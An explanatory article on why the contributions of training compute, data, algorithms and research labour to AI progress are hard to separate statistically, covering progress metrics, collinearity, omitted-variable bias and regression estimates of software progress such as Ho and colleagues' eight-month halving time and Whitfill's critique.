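# Why the causes of AI progress are hard to separate, and how forecasters simplify the problem

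## What counts as a cause of AI progress, and how progress is measured

AI progress is improvement in what the best artificial intelligence systems can do. Most current work on it concerns large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. These models have improved fast while nearly everything that goes into them has grown. Developers use more computing power for each model, collect more and better data, find more efficient training methods and hire more researchers, and AI systems now do part of the research. Forecasters disagree about how much of the improvement each of these inputs explains, and some of their forecasts depend on the answer.

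### The drivers

A driver is an input whose growth is a proposed cause of AI progress. The most familiar driver is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and such models have done better on a wide range of tasks. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts.

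Data means the text, images and artificial examples from which a model learns. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year by the same report's figures, but quality matters too, and a developer who filters out junk can get a better model from less data. Much of the newer data consists of practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) treats code that filters data better like any other research. It treats data that a company buys, or pays people to build by hand, as closer to compute, because the company can keep adding more by spending money and because such data can't be reduced to a few ideas.

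Researchers use "algorithms" to mean the design of the network and the procedure for training it. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same compute. This happened when the field moved from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better data can have the same effect. Together, better algorithms and better data make up software progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute that a given capability requires. Many papers call this "algorithmic progress". In an essay, the research group Epoch AI calls that term something of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from data.

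Extra compute can also improve a model's performance after training, when it answers questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of this and of other cheap additions to finished models. In one example, a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. On one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), this improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, though each answer cost about 200 times as much.

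The other drivers act a step earlier, by helping labs discover better software. Research labour supplies ideas and the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that neither is much use alone, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and chips are useful only when there are experiments to run. Labs cannot avoid this need for compute by running only small tests. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that changes that look good at small scale often stop looking good at large scale.

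AI help with research is the newest driver. It adds to research labour, and a lab can get more of it either from a better model or from more copies of the same one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this in a formula, with effective AI labour equal to

$$C^{\gamma}K$$

where *C* is the capability of the models, *K* is the number of AI researchers (which depends on how much compute the lab spends on running them), and the exponent γ sets how much a gain in capability is worth relative to running more copies. With γ = 2, for instance, doubling capability would do as much as running four times as many copies. Nobody outside the labs can fill in *K* with any confidence, since there are almost no public data on what labs spend on running models for research. This driver also makes the outcome one of its own causes: a better model does more of the research that produces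 the next one.

The word "compute" covers several drivers. The same chips can train models, run experiments, run AI researchers or serve customers at different times, so a company's total compute is a poor measure of any one of these uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Few outside studies have had such data.

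### Three ways to measure the outcome

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), measured before any later training. Lower is better. It suits experiments because researchers can measure it on models of any size, and it tends to fall smoothly as compute grows. But it misses much of what users care about, including gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after the measurement, and from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. The Redwood Research essay estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had been falling about threefold a year. For useful tasks such as software engineering, its guess as of May 2025 was about 4.5-fold a year, and it allowed that the figure could be substantially higher.

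The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's capability, computed from many benchmarks (41 in the June 2026 version). Individual benchmarks often stop being useful within months, because models start to get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale, so that a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. But a single score hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The score also leaves out speed and cost, and the benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning more than realistic work. Epoch AI describes an ECI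 value as an abstract number, and supplies curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores.

Time horizon has more intuitive units, which may be why people often misread it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one half. For leading models, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster after 2024. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come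 mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. Most jobs do not consist of such tasks. In a note on the metric's limits, one of the metric's main developers at METR (2026) wrote that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

The measurements are also rough. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to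 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in time horizon may partly reflect this flat stretch in difficulty, even if no driver of progress has sped up.

By 2026 the best models had outgrown the original tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

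The measures do not contradict each other much. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the choice of measure can determine which driver appears to matter. Pretraining loss, for example, does not reflect any of the work that labs have put into reinforcement learning.

### Expressing better software as compute

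Researchers mostly use compute as the common unit for comparing algorithms with hardware. The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which compute would have to rise to match its benefit. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new training method reaches the same score with a quarter of that, the gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software in use. A run that uses the full 10^24 FLOP with the new method has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, because the old method would have needed that much to do as well.

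The factor of 4 in that example came from matching the *old* score with less compute, but the last step applied it to a *new*, higher score. Davidson and colleagues instead start with a model trained on compute *C*, add the innovation, and estimate the compute *C′* that would reach the improved performance without it. They define the gain as *C′/C*. The two methods give the same number only if the innovation saves the same proportion of compute at both levels of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often treat them as the same, and that there is little experimental evidence on how much their results differ.

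The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on examples of people following instructions. The extra training improved instruction-following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have. On some other language benchmarks the equivalent increase was more than 130-fold, and on many there was no gain. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little without a named test and level of performance.

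Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, strains the idea further. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30. But the saving depends on somebody having already paid for the larger model, and it does not let a developer with the same budget go beyond what that model could do. (Readers will also meet "effective compute" in another sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for the amount of AI research work that a stock of chips can supply.)

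### Causes as counterfactuals

A claim that a driver caused some part of AI progress is a claim about what capability would have been if that driver had stayed fixed and the others had not. Ho and colleagues estimate this for training compute. The capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. If training compute had stayed fixed, they estimate, better software would still have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, or from under a fifth of the total to about nine tenths. Nobody can look up the true figure, because the record of past models covers only what developers actually built. To take Epoch AI's example, there is no record of how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

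Three problems make such questions hard to answer from the record.

A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts the estimated effect. Investment is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI notes that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. The same money also hires researchers, who find better algorithms. An analyst who plots capability against training compute will see the two rise together and attribute to compute some of the progress that came from the new researchers. Correcting for this requires data on each lab's staff spending, but when Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

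A mediator is a factor through which a cause acts. Suppose AI help lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing. The lab then has a good reason to buy more research compute, and some of the extra progress comes through that compute. Tadepalli argues that this happened at Anthropic. Whether to credit this part of the progress to AI help depends on the question. One question is how much less progress the lab would have made without AI help. The answer includes the progress from the extra compute, because the lab would not have bought that compute otherwise. A second question is how much AI help would have added under a legal cap on research compute, and that answer leaves this progress out. An analyst who holds research compute constant in a regression has answered the second question, perhaps unintentionally. Labs also buy research compute for reasons unrelated to AI help, such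 as a good funding round, so AI help does not explain all of the growth in compute.

Two explanatory variables are collinear when they move together so closely that data cannot separate their effects. Training compute and algorithms are the standard example. Each generation of leading models used more compute and newer methods than the last, so there are few examples of one improving without the other. Ho and colleagues name this correlation as a common obstacle to dividing the credit between them. Collinearity makes estimates of each variable's effect very imprecise, whereas a confounder biases them in a particular direction.

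Separating the causes of AI progress matters to forecasters mainly when the growth of one of them slows. Epoch AI thinks compute growth at the top labs could slow once they use a much larger share of the world's supply. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models such a slowdown by assuming that growth in time horizon stays proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. If half of past horizon growth had instead come from a driver that keeps its pace, horizon growth would fall by only a quarter.

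## Why causes that grow together are hard to tell apart

Forecasters look at past models to estimate how much a compute slowdown would matter. But because compute and software have grown together, very different explanations can fit the data from those models equally well.

### One trend, many explanations

Suppose that capability, on some scale, depends on training compute and on the date:

$$\text{capability} = b \times \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + g \times \text{years}$$

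Here *b* is the gain from ten times as much compute. The yearly gain from everything else is *g*, which in this simple setting means better software. Let compute grow fourfold a year, so that its logarithm rises by about 0.6 a year, and let capability rise by 0.9 units a year. (The capability numbers are for illustration.) Then

$$0.6\,b + g = 0.9$$

and any pair of values that satisfies this equation fits the record perfectly. Compute could explain all the progress, software could explain all of it, or they could share the credit. The table gives the capability growth per year that each explanation implies.

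| Explanation | *b* | *g* | Compute keeps growing fourfold a year | Compute growth slows to twofold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Software only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All three rows give the same forecast if compute keeps growing at the same rate, but if it stops growing, their forecasts range from no progress to no slowdown. Another ten years of fourfold growth wouldn't show which row is right, because it would fit all three as well as the first ten did.

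Estimates of software progress are even more sensitive to the choice of *b* and *g*. A year of better software has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 to the power *g*/*b*. That factor is 2 if *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.3, and 16 if *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.6, though both pairs fit the record equally well.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* in effect uses the compute-only row, with *b* including the algorithms that research compute makes possible. Its historical evidence is mainly the constant growth rates of OpenAI's compute and of time horizon, which have nearly the same slope on a logarithmic plot. The claim that halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth also requires assuming that research compute alone limits the discovery of algorithms. The paper calls this assumption contestable. It may well be right, but the two lines could look the same even if it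 were wrong.

### When the overlap is only partial

Real models do not sit exactly on a trend line. Some have more compute than is usual for their date and some have less, and a regression uses these deviations to separate compute from time. The variance inflation factor measures how much the remaining overlap costs:

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

where *r* is the correlation between date and log compute. The variance of the estimated *b* is larger by this factor than it would be if date and compute were unrelated and everything else stayed the same. At *r* = 0.95 the factor is about 10, and at *r* = 0.99 it is about 50. Error bars grow with its square root, so they are about three and seven times as wide. Put differently, 200 models with a correlation of 0.99 pin down *b* about as well as four models with no correlation would.

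Correlations this high are easy to get. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years, with releases spread evenly over the period. The correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute is 0.95 if a typical model's compute is off the trend by a factor of 1.9, and 0.99 if it is off by a factor of 1.3.

Suppose an analyst has 50 models with a correlation of 0.99. The true values are *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.3, and each model's capability scatters around the equation by about 0.3 units. The 95% interval for *b* then runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7, and the interval for *g* from about −0.1 to 0.7. Yet the interval for the overall trend, 0.6*b* + *g*, is only 0.84 to 0.96, because an estimate of *b* that is too high comes with an estimate of *g* that is too low. The analyst therefore knows quite precisely how fast capability has been rising, but very little about how much each cause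 contributed.

The precision of *b* depends on the number of models multiplied by the variance of their deviations from the compute trend. To halve the error bars, the analyst needs either four times as many models of the same kind or deviations that are twice as large on the logarithmic scale (for example, a typical factor of 4 instead of 2). A longer record helps only by adding models, because extending the trend doesn't make the deviations from it any larger.

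In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted terms for year, compute and data to a set of image-recognition models. Very different parameter values often fitted about equally well, which they attributed to a small and imperfect dataset. In an online discussion of the study, a reader suggested that the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because all researchers increase their compute at a similar rate over time. The reader added that the method works only because papers from the same year differ somewhat in compute, and that it would fail entirely if compute and year were perfectly correlated. One of the researchers agreed. These differences were enough to estimate a separate effect for each driver, but too small to show whether better algorithms make extra compute more valuable. The effect of more training data was hard to estimate for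 a different reason. More than half of the models used exactly the same set of images, so the amount of data varied little.

### When better-funded labs also have better software

All the information about *b* comes from models with more or less compute than the trend, so it matters why a lab has more or less. Let *q* be the amount by which a model's software is better than the average for its date, in units of capability. The analyst cannot observe it. The true relationship is

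$$\text{capability} = b \times \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + g \times \text{years} + q$$

but the analyst leaves out *q*. Let *d* be the model's deviation from the compute trend, in powers of ten, and define

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(d, q)}{\text{Var}(d)}$$

This is how much better the software tends to be, on average, in models with ten times the usual compute for their date. When the analyst compares models with more and less compute, each tenfold step brings the effect of the compute, *b*, and also λ units of better software. The regression credits both to compute. In a large sample the estimates approach

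$$\hat b = b + \lambda, \qquad \hat g = g - 0.6\,\lambda$$

The estimate of *g* moves the other way because the overall trend is still 0.9, and *g* is what remains after subtracting compute's share. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) derives the equivalent result for training set size.

There are good arguments for λ being positive and for it being negative. A rich lab can buy more chips, hire better researchers and run more experiments, which would make λ positive. Suppose the true values are again *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.3, and λ is 0.3. The analyst then estimates *b* = 1.3 and *g* = 0.12. This estimate puts software progress at a factor of about 1.3 a year when it is really 2, so a forecast for a world without compute growth is too pessimistic.

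But a latecomer with few chips has a strong reason to find efficient methods, and it can copy published ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months using less training compute. A lab with weaker methods can also compensate with a bigger training run. According to a comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely believed to be examples. If λ is −0.3, the analyst estimates *b* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.48, and software progress appears to be a factor of almost 5 a year.

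The correct sign for language models is unsettled. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the efficiency of developers across 809 models. Developers with larger models appeared to get less out of their compute, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the reverse. The estimate is also partly circular, because working out a developer's efficiency requires a value for *b*, and if that value is too high, developers of large models will look inefficient even when they are not.

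Adding more models of the same kind narrows the error bars but does not reduce this bias. Collinearity makes the bias worse. If labs' software varies as much as before and is just as strongly correlated with their compute, halving the typical deviation of their compute from its trend doubles λ. Only the estimate of the overall trend is unaffected, because 0.6(*b* + λ) + (*g* − 0.6λ) still equals 0.6*b* + *g*. A forecaster who assumes that compute and everything else will keep growing at their past pace can therefore ignore the hidden differences between labs.

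Random errors in the compute figures also distort the split, by making compute look less important and software progress look larger. Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a third party's estimates for several large proprietary models. Suppose that models typically deviate from the compute trend by a factor of 2, and that estimates of their compute are typically wrong by a random factor of 2 as well. Half the variance in the measured deviations is then error, and the estimate of *b* falls by half. An analyst would find *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.6 when the true values are 1 and 0.3, and would report sixteenfold software progress instead of twofold. The bias is much smaller in a dataset with a wide spread of compute, like that of Mertens and colleagues. They got similar results when they dropped the models with third-party estimates.

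### Why the drivers move together

The most obvious reason that chips and research staff grow together is that the same investment pays for both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves researchers out of its main model, partly because a slowdown in compute would probably come with a slowdown in hiring. That may be reasonable for a forecast, but the shared funding also means that past data contain few cases of a lab expanding its research staff while its compute stood still.

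Larger training runs also make research more worthwhile. A method that saves a tenth of the compute saves $100,000 on a $1 million run and $100 million on a $1 billion run, so a lab with bigger runs can justify having more researchers look for such methods. Some mistakes may go uncorrected until they become expensive. The Chinchilla correction of 2022 changed the field's rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years to appear partly because the error made little difference until training runs were huge.

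Researchers could develop some methods only because they had the compute to test them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. That amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of the innovations that needed almost none. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper computing does not explain all of the increase. Experiments on larger clusters also tended to use more operations.

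Even so, software progress is not just a by-product of compute. Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But his figures leave out failed experiments and many later large-scale tests, so they understate how much compute the work used.

Some changes happen so close together that there is little data on one without the others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In the same few months, labs also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to devote more compute to answering questions. An analyst could give each change its own yes-or-no variable in a regression, but nearly all the variables would switch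 from no to yes at the same time.

The choice of which models to train and publish removes much of the remaining variation. A lab competing for the lead normally combines its best methods with a large amount of compute, since it has little reason to spend that much compute on outdated methods. Methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, so there is also little demand for small models that use them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found no direct example in their data of the largest compute savings that their estimates imply for 2014 to 2023. Such an example would require someone to have trained an early kind of model with an enormous amount of compute, which they think is unlikely.

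Labs could publish more data. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they rarely share pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve in response to one from OpenAI. Such curves give outsiders a better measure of the outcome, but not of the compute or software that produced it.

### Data that would separate them

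The most useful models for separating compute from software are those with unusual amounts of compute for their date. In the example above, a model with a tenth of the usual compute should fall 1.5 units below the trend if compute explains all the progress, 1 unit below if *b* is 1, and no distance below if software explains all of it. With a scatter of 0.3 units, even a few such models would be enough to distinguish these cases, provided that their software was typical of the time.

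GPT-5 shows why that condition matters. It used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet in its high-reasoning setting it scored 0.56 units higher on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which is about a year of progress at the usual pace. So training compute can't explain every gain. But GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4.5 did not, and OpenAI may have used less training compute because its newer methods made that enough. An analyst who treats GPT-5's software as typical will underestimate the value of compute.

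Comparing labs at one date removes the effect of time, and the amount of compute used varies widely between models. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. But hidden differences in software are also large, and they estimate that some developers of smaller models get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Comparing models from the same developer removes any advantage that a lab has across all its models, but at the ten main developers the remaining differences in efficiency spanned a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because 770 of the models on its main source, a public leaderboard, derive from 211 base models.

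An outside shock to the supply of compute would avoid the problem of labs choosing their own compute. A fire at a chip factory or a delay in connecting a data centre, for example, might leave a lab with a quarter of the compute it had planned for its next model. Because the accident is unrelated to the quality of the lab's software, a new model that fell 0.6 units short of expectations would be evidence for *b* = 1. An analyst would have to measure the effect soon after the accident, because the shortage would also delay the lab's experiments and so slow its later software progress. A long shortage might also change what researchers work on. Barnett expects that strict limits on compute could push them towards methods that need less of it.

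Experiments are more direct, because the researcher changes one cause and keeps the other fixed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, call them the best way to get better evidence, though few researchers can afford to run them at the scale of the leading models.

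## Estimating software progress from a record of past models

Because such experiments are expensive, researchers have mostly estimated software progress by regression. They collect published models, record each one's size, release date and performance, and fit a formula with separate terms for scale and time. Nobody can measure the quality of a model's software directly, so they use its release date as a proxy.

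### From a scaling law to a rate of progress

The formula starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The usual choice is the law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in the paper behind the Chinchilla correction:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite network and finite data. Those errors shrink faster as the network or the dataset grows if the exponents α and β are larger.

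A scaling law describes a single way of building and training models. To let the software improve, Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study of language models, replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with *t*, the number of years since a reference date:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

If *g_D* is 0.7, for example, a model gets as much out of its text as a model from the year before would have got out of twice as much. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

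$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\exp(-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t) + B\,D^{-\beta}\exp(-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t)$$

where α_year = α*g_N* and β_year = β*g_D* are the rates at which the two errors shrink each year when *N* and *D* stay the same. A computer then searches for the constants that best reproduce the losses of past models. Dividing each yearly rate by its exponent gives the growth of effective parameters and effective data, so that *g_D* = β_year/β.

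Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls by a factor of *e*^(*g_N* + *g_D*) each year and halves every ln 2/(*g_N* + *g_D*) years. In the published fit, β_year is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so *g_D* is about 1.27, while *g_N* is close to zero. The compute needed therefore falls about 3.6-fold a year, or by half every six and a half months.

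### Image models

Erdil and Besiroglu had introduced this approach two years earlier, with a dataset of more than 100 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They predicted accuracy instead of loss, and used compute instead of the number of parameters because it fitted better. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Over a year, the compute needed would fall eightfold if the halving time were 4 months, and by about 28% if it were 25 months.

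An older method avoids the regression by choosing a performance target and measuring how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reran well-known image models to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. But the measured rate depends heavily on the target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, the halving time was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and less than a month for 88%. A hard target makes algorithms look more important, because early models could have reached it only with an enormous amount of compute, if at all. The regression gives a single rate only because the researchers assumed that the same rate applies to every target.

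### Language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. All the results were losses on the same few collections of text, taken from Wikipedia and an older benchmark, Penn Treebank. Only 231 of the models also had a known release date, number of parameters and dataset size, and the main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper.

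The team compared about 90 versions of the formula. For each, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted the formula to the rest, and checked how well it predicted that model's loss. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out losses. This version sets *E* to zero because the data were too poor to estimate it.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" concludes that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. From 2014 to 2023, the total reduction was about 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training grew about a millionfold.

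The regression did not show whether the gains came from using parameters better or from using data better. Neither yearly rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 1,000 resampled versions of the dataset, a higher estimate of one rate came with a lower estimate of the other, but their sum was positive about 95% of the time. As with compute and time, the regression estimated the total much more precisely than the parts.

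People cite two different confidence intervals for the eight-month figure because the paper changed between its first version and the one presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

| Halving time in months | First version, March 2024 | NeurIPS version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (95%: 2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several specifications combined | 7.8 (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (95%: 0.9 to 24.6) |
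| Headline | about 8 (95%: 5 to 14) | about 8 (90%: 2 to 22) |

The quoted interval widened largely because Ho and colleagues switched from the result of their preferred specification to the range across specifications. The first version of their paper took its 5 to 14 months from the preferred specification alone. The NeurIPS abstract gives the range across specifications, which was already wide in March. The team had also corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined specifications, so that disagreement between different formulas counted for more.

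*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses the narrower interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, with an estimate of 8.4 months. Ho's 2026 essay gives the newer range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, equivalent to 2 to 22 months, but labels it a 95% interval, whereas the abstract gives 90%.

Even the wide interval does not account for every reasonable modeling choice. When Ho and colleagues measured data by the number of tokens used in training, including repeats, instead of by the size of the dataset, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. That means sixteenfold progress a year instead of fourfold. When they also assumed a single pass through the data for models with no recorded number of passes, the interval included the possibility of no progress. They distrust these variants because repeated text is less useful for training each time, and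 some papers reported hundreds of passes through the same data. A simpler check, looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, which are slower than the main estimate but within its range.

### What the assumptions remove

To make the regression work, the researchers had to assume that software quality depends only on the date, which means that all labs have equally good software at any given time. They also had to assume that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

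Using the date alone removes the need to observe software. Any improvement that the growth of models and datasets doesn't explain is counted as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that more capital and labour don't explain and that economists therefore attribute to technology. Such a residual also includes the effects of other things that changed over the years. Ho and colleagues estimate that increasing the amount of text a model can read at once reduced losses by 10% to 60% as much as all algorithmic progress did. One could count that as an algorithmic improvement. Other changes, such as new ways of preparing the test text, are harder to count as progress. The team argue that the measured gains are too large for changes in testing to explain.

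They also modeled the effect of the date as a smooth exponential, which averages an uneven series of discoveries into one rate. They estimate that a single discovery, the Transformer, was worth about as much as a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or roughly two years of average progress. When they allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a year between 2016 and 2020, only a change in 2017 made a pronounced difference, though the dataset was too small to rule out modest changes in other years. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year separately, but had too few early models, and they warn against reading their result as evidence of a constant pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that reasoning models may have sped up software progress, which an average rate cannot show.

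Treating all labs as equal in software quality means that two models released on the same day can differ in loss only because of their size, their data or chance. Without this assumption, the regression cannot cleanly estimate the exponents α and β, and every rate of progress is calculated by dividing by them.

The assumption that software helps equally at every scale removes any interaction between compute and algorithms. A single rate of software progress can then describe both a student's small model and a leading lab's largest, and a forecaster can apply it to scales that nobody has tried. The data provide little evidence for or against this assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time or differed between Transformers and other networks, and these predicted left-out results almost as well as the preferred one. Later experiments found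 that the assumption fails for some important innovations. If they are right, the regression counts gains that labs could only get by using more compute as software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that this would also inflate estimates of how much faster software improves when more researchers work on it.

### Whitfill's criticism

In August 2025, Whitfill challenged the assumption that labs have equally good software. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. He gave each model its own deviation ε from the average quality for its date:

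$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\, e^{g_D t+\varepsilon}$$

Omitting ε from the regression causes omitted-variable bias, with data in the role of compute. The estimated rate β_year/β is too low if labs with better algorithms also use more data, and too high if they use less.

Whitfill expects some correlation because labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms do in small experiments. He is less sure of its direction, since good algorithms can also reduce the need for data. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms were so much better than xAI's that Anthropic could release the better model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cared only about being ahead, it would have no reason to use more, and the studies would have overestimated progress.

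To see how large the error could be, he simulated losses for models with the same dates and dataset sizes as those of Ho and colleagues, setting true progress in the use of data at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much variation in software between labs he assumed, and he cautions against taking their exact size too seriously.

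Whitfill compares two estimates of the exponent β. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37. He puts the estimate of Ho and colleagues at about 0.04 (their NeurIPS version has 0.03). The rate of progress is β_year/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides this growth rate by about nine. A threefold yearly saving would then shrink to 1.13-fold, and the halving time would lengthen from eight months to six years.

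Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap, and explained that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where scaling laws with large and small exponents have similar slopes, which makes the two hard to distinguish using their data. The formula used in the experiments also includes the unavoidable loss *E*, which Ho and colleagues set to zero, and this could make their remaining exponents smaller. The exponents barely changed when they put *E* back, but their data determine *E* so poorly that this is only weak evidence that omitting it didn't matter.

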